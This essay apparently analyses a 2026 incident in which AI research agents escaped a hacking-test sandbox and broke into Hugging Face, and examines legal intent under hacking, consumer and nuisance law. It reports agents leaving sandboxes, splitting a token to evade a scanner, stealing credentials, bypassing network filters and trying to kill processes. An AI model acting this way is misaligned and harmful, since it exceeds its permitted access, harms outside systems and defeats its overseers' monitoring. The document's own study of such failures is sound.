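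Other public evidence also made an escape easier to foresee. In April, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had bypassed network restrictions without being asked to. OpenAI was also running its test with very large reasoning allowances, whereas the paper's main experiments stopped each attempt after two hours. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding new successful attacks well after the second hour. Extra time also lets an agent with an impossible task keep looking for another way.

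### A model that had already left its sandbox

By then, one of OpenAI's own models had escaped its sandbox. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the OpenAI post on persistence that Breunig quotes, describes a test in which an internal long-running model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. The model found one. Its instructions were to post the result only on Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the result on GitHub as pull request 287, a proposed change to the benchmark's code. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it.

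The instructions in that case conflicted, which makes the model's conduct a little easier to excuse. A second incident is closer to what happened in July. The model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to a problem it was working on, and tried to take them from the server running the test. A scanner blocked the model's command because it contained a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces that were rejoined when the command ran, and openly described this as a way to get past the scanner.

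OpenAI does not date these incidents, but they probably happened no later than the first half of June. In its post of 20 July, OpenAI says that it had begun restoring access to the model "several weeks ago", after pausing access, writing new tests, retraining the model and building a monitor. The GitHub request may be older. OpenAI says that Claude Opus 4.7 built on that request when the company Prime Intellect tested Claude on the same benchmark, and Prime Intellect's account of its Claude runs seems to have been online by mid-May. If that account describes the same test, OpenAI's model had left its sandbox by then.

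By the time the on-call staff considered the alert of 27 June, other people at OpenAI had very probably already watched a persistent model break out of a sandbox to finish a task. News of this probably also reached more senior people than the message board did, since somebody had to approve the pause.

The pause counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company withdrew a valuable model from its own staff, apparently before any outsider knew how the result had got onto GitHub. It then added a monitor that reviewed whole sessions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. In a replay of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop.

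But OpenAI did not apply the lesson widely enough. In June and July, it ran another persistent model in hacking tests with the usual safeguards off and without equivalent monitoring. Neither of its accounts says whether the two models were related. By coincidence, OpenAI published its post about the first model on the day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The post says that OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. That may well be true of the supervised use the post described, but it offered little reassurance about tests without the same supervision.

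### What OpenAI did after detection

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's alert about unusual activity on accounts connected with the software store came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and login credentials, from a service where OpenAI stored them. On 20 July, the two companies compared the stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

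By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the known workloads that used the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, but it overlooked one version from the same family until 29 July. Gear Live (2026) reports that OpenAI also shut down the computing service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had also gone beyond their intended limits at two outside testing partners.

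OpenAI then extended its monitoring. It had long used AI systems to check its models' written reasoning, but mainly when staff used the models for programming, not in research runs. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, the run had continued even though responders had confirmed that something was wrong.

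OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim may be optimistic, because the company now knows what to look for. But it already had similar monitors for other work, so it could probably have monitored the tests earlier without inventing much. The intrusion therefore looks more preventable, but this isn't evidence either way about whether anyone wanted it.

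OpenAI stopped work again in September. By its account, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

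### Is later conduct evidence of earlier intention?

There was already good reason to doubt that OpenAI wanted the attack, and its decision to pause training and shelve a model, both expensive steps, adds to that doubt. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had knowingly accepted a risk of something like it. Its response is weak evidence on this question, since a company that had accepted the risk might react to a scandal in much the same way as one that had not.

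Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose we think it equally likely that OpenAI had always taken containment seriously and that it had knowingly neglected it for the sake of speed. After a scandal, we would expect a serious company to pause training with a probability of 0.9, and a neglectful one with a probability of 0.7, because customers and regulators are watching. Seeing the pause raises the chance that OpenAI was serious from 50% to

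0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%.

A neglectful company has much less reason to pause before outsiders know about the problem, so the probability of such a pause might be 0.6 for a company that is not neglectful and 0.2 for one that is. The pause would then raise the chance that the company is not neglectful to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

OpenAI paused its long-running model before the scandal, so the pause is better evidence of its earlier attitude than anything it did in August. Its decision to let the ExploitGym run continue also came before the scandal, but suggests the opposite attitude. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI took containment seriously when the people using a model reported trouble, and much less seriously in automated tests that few people were watching.

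Later conduct can count against earlier decisions. In June, OpenAI let a run continue after several agents had used its software store to get into other parts of the network. In September, it stopped work after one agent got past a network filter. If the later standard was right, the earlier one was too low. The change shows that OpenAI learned something from the intrusion, but not that it had been careful enough beforehand.

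### Outside researchers and three dismissals

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. A company with nothing to hide about what it knew might let outsiders look in this way. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place a team of six in the company for four months. The team will examine training data and records of interventions in training to test, among other things, OpenAI's claim that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. This is a real improvement, because METR could not investigate training in August.

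The agreements are less useful for finding out who knew what before the intrusion. METR had asked to study internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as its example, but the agreed scope is narrower. The researchers have no access to Slack, where staff may have discussed the message board in May and June. Apollo can't publish findings based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable.

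The critic thezvi also points out that the pilot falls well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the pilot as support for its commitments under a White House accord. The company was also facing a new lawsuit from California, which alleges a wider loss of control over its models. This political pressure makes the pilot weaker evidence of candour than an unprompted offer would have been, although its findings could be just as informative.

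In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the intrusion, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no further details, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

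Without those details, an outsider can't tell who is right. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping others find out what had happened, and its promises of openness are less credible. But that would mainly be evidence of how much OpenAI wanted to control information in October, and would not show that anyone had wanted agents to escape in July.

### The intrusion on the remaining questions

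Until late May, the agents' behaviour looks like a problem that OpenAI could have foreseen but failed to monitor. Around 26 May, some staff learned of the message board and the forbidden internet access, though there is no public evidence that their managers did. On 27 June, on-call staff knew that agents were misusing the company's network and let the run continue, so OpenAI accepted that misuse as a side effect of testing. It repaired the store in July before restarting the tests, which suggests it thought it had dealt with the danger. By then a careful developer would have expected agents to try to leave the sandbox again and watched them much more closely. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack on Hugging Face or was willing to accept one. After discovering the attack, the company stopped the models, disclosed what had happened and adopted stricter rules, although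 these steps hurt its own interests considerably.

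## How the law treats intent when a company's agents break in

If nobody at OpenAI expected its agents to attack Hugging Face, the company has a good defence to a charge of computer crime but a much weaker one to the suit that California filed on 16 November 2026. The main hacking laws in the United States and Britain punish people who mean to get into a computer without permission. California relies instead on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which can make a company liable for harm it didn't intend.

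### Four grades of fault

The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes. The code distinguishes four grades of fault, which many American states have adopted. The table applies them to an invented company whose agent breaks into a hospital's computers during a test.

| Grade | State of mind | The company in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's conscious object | Wants the agent to get into the hospital |
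| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Is sure that the agent will get in, and starts it for some other reason |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Sees a serious risk that the agent will get in, and takes it without good reason |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Doesn't notice the risk, though a careful developer would have |

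In legal terms, Bratman's Terror Bomber acts with purpose and his Strategic Bomber acts with knowledge. A company that accepts a side effect acts with knowledge if it is practically certain the effect will occur, and may be reckless if it sees only a risk. Criminal negligence usually requires a gross departure from reasonable care, but in an ordinary civil suit a lack of reasonable care is enough.

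English law has a broader idea of intention. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords held that a jury may find that a defendant intended a result he knew was virtually certain. An English jury could therefore find that Strategic Bomber intended to kill the children.

Courts can also combine what a company's employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeal court let a jury combine what different employees knew about the bank's duty to report large cash withdrawals, since a company could otherwise escape liability by dividing up the work. By the same reasoning, a court might treat OpenAI as knowing both what one team saw in May and what its responders found in June. Courts have been much less willing to combine employees' intentions.

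### Intentional access in American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. One of its offences covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information by doing so. Its offences for causing damage require different levels of fault. It is a crime to damage a computer deliberately by sending it code. It is also a crime to access a computer intentionally without permission and recklessly cause damage as a result. If such access causes both damage and loss, it is a lesser crime even without recklessness.

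The last two offences require little or no fault about the damage, but both still require intentional access. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and their written reasoning shows that many of them knew this was outside their task. But nobody can prosecute an AI model, so a prosecutor would have to show that people at OpenAI intended the access. The people at OpenAI intended the agents to attack the test programs, which the company had set up for that purpose.

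Victims can also sue under the Act, but they have to prove one of the same violations. They cannot sue under it for negligent software design, a limit OpenAI could cite if Hugging Face sued over a badly built sandbox.

### The Morris worm

The best-known case about a program that did more harm than its author wanted is *United States v. Morris* (1991). On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show that network security was inadequate. According to the appeal court's opinion, he designed the worm to spread widely without attracting attention and to take up little of each computer's time.

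The worm got in by four routes: a flaw in an email program, a flaw in a program that gave information about users, a feature that let one computer trust another, and guessed passwords. Too many copies would slow a computer down and reveal the worm, so Morris programmed it to check whether each computer already had a copy. He worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report one, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy.

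Morris had badly underestimated how often computers would receive the question. A computer that answered "yes" 70 times would take on about ten extra copies, and each of those would start questioning other computers. Machines around the country slowed down or stopped working. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site from $200 to more than $53,000.

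A jury convicted Morris under a statute that then covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby prevents their authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. On appeal, he argued that "intentionally" applied to the harm as well as the access, so the government should have had to prove that he intended to stop people from using their computers and cause a loss.

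The court held that the requirement of intent applied only to the access. The 1984 version of the law had stated a mental requirement twice, once for the access and once for what followed, and in 1986 Congress kept only the first. Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, since he had accounts on several of the connected computers. The court replied that he had not used the two faulty programs for anything related to their intended function, and that the worm had guessed passwords to get into computers where he had no account. It upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

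### How far the comparison with OpenAI goes

Morris and OpenAI both started software that could break into computers on its own, and both misjudged what many copies of it would do. Morris was convicted even though he did not pick each computer the worm entered, so a company that told its agents to break into whatever might hold an answer couldn't defend itself by saying it had never heard of Hugging Face.

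The precautions Morris and OpenAI took are evidence against purpose, but they also make it harder to claim that the danger was unimaginable. Morris's check for existing copies shows that he didn't want the worm to overwhelm computers and that he had thought about this danger. OpenAI's sandbox likewise shows that the company wanted to keep agents in and knew they might get out.

The two cases differ in whether the access was intended. Morris wrote his worm to break into computers, and only the scale of the disruption was a mistake. OpenAI says that it wanted its agents to stay inside the test, and no public evidence contradicts this. The rule under which Morris was convicted therefore helps OpenAI, because it requires a prosecutor to prove that the defendant intended the access, though not the damage.

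A closer comparison would be an imaginary Morris who tests his worm on a sealed laboratory network, from which it escapes through an unknown hole. He would probably be innocent under the Act. If a colleague had warned him that worms kept finding holes in the network and he continued anyway, he might be reckless about whether the worm would reach other people's computers. But the Act punishes recklessness about damage only after an intentional break-in, so it would still probably not apply. Much of the worst evidence against OpenAI, including its decision to let the test continue on 27 June, points to this kind of recklessness, which the Act probably does not cover.

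The defence would fail if a company learned that its agents were inside someone else's system and knowingly left them there. OpenAI says that on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, it linked the attack to its agents. Other evidence could put the date earlier, which helps explain why a group of states asked for all material on the company's "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion. They made the request on 4 August in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which also covers all material on the pre-release model and any use of ExploitGym.

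### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

The first offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to cause a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access to a program or data and knowing at the time that the access is unauthorised. Starting an AI agent easily counts as causing a computer to perform a function, so it doesn't matter that the agent chose the later steps. The person doesn't need to have a particular computer in mind.

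But the knowledge requirement would protect a company that thought its agents could reach only the test, even if it should have known otherwise. Leaving aside whether British courts would have jurisdiction, OpenAI's defence would be much the same as in the United States.

A separate offence covers impairing the operation of a computer, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. Parliament added a more serious version in 2015 for acts that cause or risk serious damage, for instance to human welfare or the economy. But both offences require the person to know that the act is unauthorised. So, as in America, a company can be reckless about whether its agents will reach a stranger's computer and still not commit either offence.

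Prosecutors have an easier case when someone uses an agent to attack a target they chose. A customer who tells an agent to steal a rival's files intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, even if the agent uses a method the customer didn't expect. These laws work best in such cases because they were written for people who use computers as tools.

### California's suit

California's civil suit is the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. The state makes its factual allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has tested them.

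In the complaint, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models. OpenAI's own account of the July test is consistent with this second allegation, but a developer can remove a safeguard to measure a model's full ability without wanting the model to do harm.

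Bonta's complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, a phrase that covers two grades of fault. A company that ignored the signs was probably reckless, while one that missed them may have been only negligent. Alleging either is sensible, since the state doesn't yet have OpenAI's internal records and may not need to prove the more serious version. But in his newsletter on 22 November, Bonta kept only that version, writing that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

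In the complaint, Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. "Lost control" could cover anything from an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website to one breaking into a government database.

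The dates of the incidents matter as much as their number. Incidents that OpenAI knew about before 11 July would help to show that it had warning of the attack. Later ones would not be evidence of what it knew then, but they would support California's claim that the danger continues.

### The claim about culture

Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This resembles Kerr's explanation of the insurance clerks, because a culture that rewards speed can make an accident likely without anyone choosing it. Bonta's claim therefore doesn't conflict with OpenAI's statement that the attack was unintended.

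The claim is hard to test in this general form. OpenAI withdrew a valuable long-running model from its own staff before the scandal, which is evidence against the claim, but the hacking tests restarted a day or so after the software store was rebuilt, which is evidence for it. The state also makes a more specific allegation, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. This is easier to check. If the policies called for monitoring, a court could compare them with what OpenAI did, without having to judge the attitude of the whole company.

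The best new evidence about foresight comes from Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI employee and its first security hire, who told KQED that one focus of the work there had been what happens when models can "reward-hack their way through the infrastructure" they use. This is close to what happened in July. It shows that someone at the company had thought of the general danger, but not that the managers of the 2026 tests had heard about it. Herbert-Voss, who now runs a security company, also called the problem "really difficult" to defend against. That helps OpenAI against an accusation that its defences failed, but not against one that it ran the test without watching.

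### What California does not have to prove

California's first claim rests on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. If that is a fair summary of what OpenAI said, the company is in a difficult position, because NPR reports that it has admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. Vague promises of "appropriate" safeguards would be easier to defend.

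California can prove unfairness without showing that OpenAI wanted the harm. The "unlawful" part depends on a violation of another law, so if California relied on a hacking law that requires knowing or intentional access, it would have to prove that mental state.

The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Reuters reports that the state accuses OpenAI of interfering with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and courts judge reasonableness largely by weighing the harm against the conduct's social value. The state argues that unsafe testing has too little value to justify the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users.

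OpenAI's knowledge may be part of that comparison, though its wishes are not. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld public nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The plaintiffs had to show that the companies knew of the danger when they promoted the paint, but not that the companies wanted to poison children. OpenAI ran its agents itself rather than selling them to someone else to run, so a court might require less proof of knowledge. Bonta repeatedly alleges that OpenAI "knew" its models were dangerous, which prepares his case for the stricter test.

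The state wants a court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each person who received a misleading statement, a million recipients could mean penalties of up to $5 billion. California's Supreme Court used a similar count in a 1973 case about misleading encyclopedia sales.

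Intent matters again when a California court sets the penalty, because the court must consider how wilful the misconduct was. OpenAI could therefore face a larger penalty for ignoring the signs than for missing them, even if either is enough to make it liable.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he added that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which Bonta disputes. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public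 information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, an account also reported in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

The first part of the reply is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, since Anthropic's models broke into three companies and California hasn't sued Anthropic over it. But a fault can be common and still be unreasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm, because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, and the court said that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. And the more laboratories have the same trouble with their agents, the harder it is for any of them to call it unforeseeable.

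Four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together on 12 November, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), and so avoided the charge of singling out one company. They rely on the same consumer law as California, but private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

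The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement calling the attack evidence that agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". California mocks talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, but it doesn't allege that a human directed the attack. OpenAI denies that the attack was purposeful, while California alleges that it was foreseeable and that OpenAI took inadequate care. Both could be right, in which case California could still win. No court had ruled on either of California's claims by late November.

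### How courts infer purpose from conduct

When a law does require purpose, courts rarely have a confession, so they look at what the defendant did. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film and music companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away file-sharing software. People used the software overwhelmingly to copy music and films illegally, but it also had lawful uses. In an earlier case about Sony's video recorder, the Supreme Court had refused to infer a wrongful purpose merely from the sale of a product that some customers misuse.

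The Court unanimously held that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", as shown by clear statements or other active steps. It pointed to three kinds of evidence. Both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service known for illegal copying. Neither had tried to develop filters. Both sold advertising, so their income rose with use of the software. The Court added that the failure to filter wouldn't have been enough without the other evidence. A missing safeguard should be treated with similar caution in AI cases, since almost any developer could have installed one more.

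Virginia's allegations about Grok's image tool follow a similar pattern, combining an advertised "spicy mode", missing safeguards and a wish for growth. The attack on Hugging Face has almost nothing in common with Grokster's business, because nobody advertised the attack and OpenAI earned nothing from it. OpenAI did promote its models' persistence and teamwork, but those traits have so many lawful uses that promoting them is more like selling Sony's video recorder than like Grokster's appeal to Napster users.

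*Cox v. Sony* (2026) made purpose harder to prove in copyright cases. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox many thousands of notices about customers who shared music illegally, and accused it of keeping those customers for their subscription fees. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeal court threw out the damages amount but agreed that Cox had contributed to the copying by continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing.

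The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a provider must intend people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. It isn't enough that the provider kept serving customers while knowing that some would infringe. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had unnecessarily ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

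Grokster's purpose resembled Terror Bomber's, and the Court treated Cox more like Strategic Bomber. If the same rule applied to Grok's images, keeping the tool running after learning of the abuse would not prove that xAI had the required intention, but promoting the tool for that use might. However, these copyright decisions don't control state consumer law or nuisance, and they concern companies that supply a tool to someone else who breaks the law. OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it had no customer to blame.

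### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

European regulators can avoid some of this work of inferring intent because the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. An intention that appears in none of these doesn't count. A provider that advertises a "spicy mode" has therefore made sexual content part of the tool's purpose, whatever its executives say later.

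The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk will have to assess the dangers of such misuse as well as those of intended use. Banning a use in the terms of use can put it outside the intended purpose, but these providers will still have to assess its dangers if it is reasonably foreseeable.

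Neither definition fits the July attack very well. "Misuse" suggests an action by a user, whereas OpenAI's agents departed from their task without a user asking them to. The Act also largely excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model and thought the testing was confined to a sandbox. Regulators would have to decide whether an accidental internet connection means that a sandbox test took place in real-world conditions.

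### Judging conduct by objective standards

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, proposed a more general solution in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs lack the kind of intentions the law usually examines. A company could therefore escape a rule that requires intention by giving a person's work to a program. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin would judge AI by objective standards, such as whether its conduct was reasonable, or treat it as intending the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies that design and use the AI would be responsible for it, much as an employer is responsible for employees.

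Negligence law has a simple formula for such a standard. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a hacking test to install monitoring costs $2 million. Without it, there is a 5% chance that agents will break into another company and cause $100 million of damage, so the expected loss is $5 million. If monitoring would prevent the break-in, omitting it is negligent. If it would prevent only half of such break-ins, it still saves an expected $2.5 million and is worth installing. The company's hopes don't appear anywhere in the formula.

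This approach suits cases like the July attack because a court could ask whether a careful laboratory would have run those agents with that sandbox and so little monitoring, without having to decide whether a model can intend anything. It would also give executives less reason to stay ignorant and their staff less reason to avoid putting concerns in writing.

But Ayres and Balkin's argument is mainly about programs' lack of intentions, and the people who make up a company do have intentions. Suppose a laboratory wants a rival's data and tests its agents in a sandbox that looks secure but has one hole, deliberately left open. An inspector who checked only for the usual precautions might approve the sandbox. Messages in which managers discussed the hole would show that the laboratory was using the test to steal the data.

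Knowing what a company wanted also helps a court choose a remedy. A careless laboratory will probably follow an order to monitor its agents, because it gains nothing from their break-ins. But a laboratory that profits from the break-ins has a reason to comply only formally and find another way to continue them, so a court would have to supervise it much more closely or stop the tests altogether.

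Objective standards are also hard to apply in practice. Courts can compare a surgeon with other surgeons, but only a few companies have run thousands of persistent agents in a hacking test, and several of them have had break-ins. Until there is a settled standard of care, a company's own records of what its staff feared and what they proposed to do about it may be the best evidence of what a careful developer would have done.
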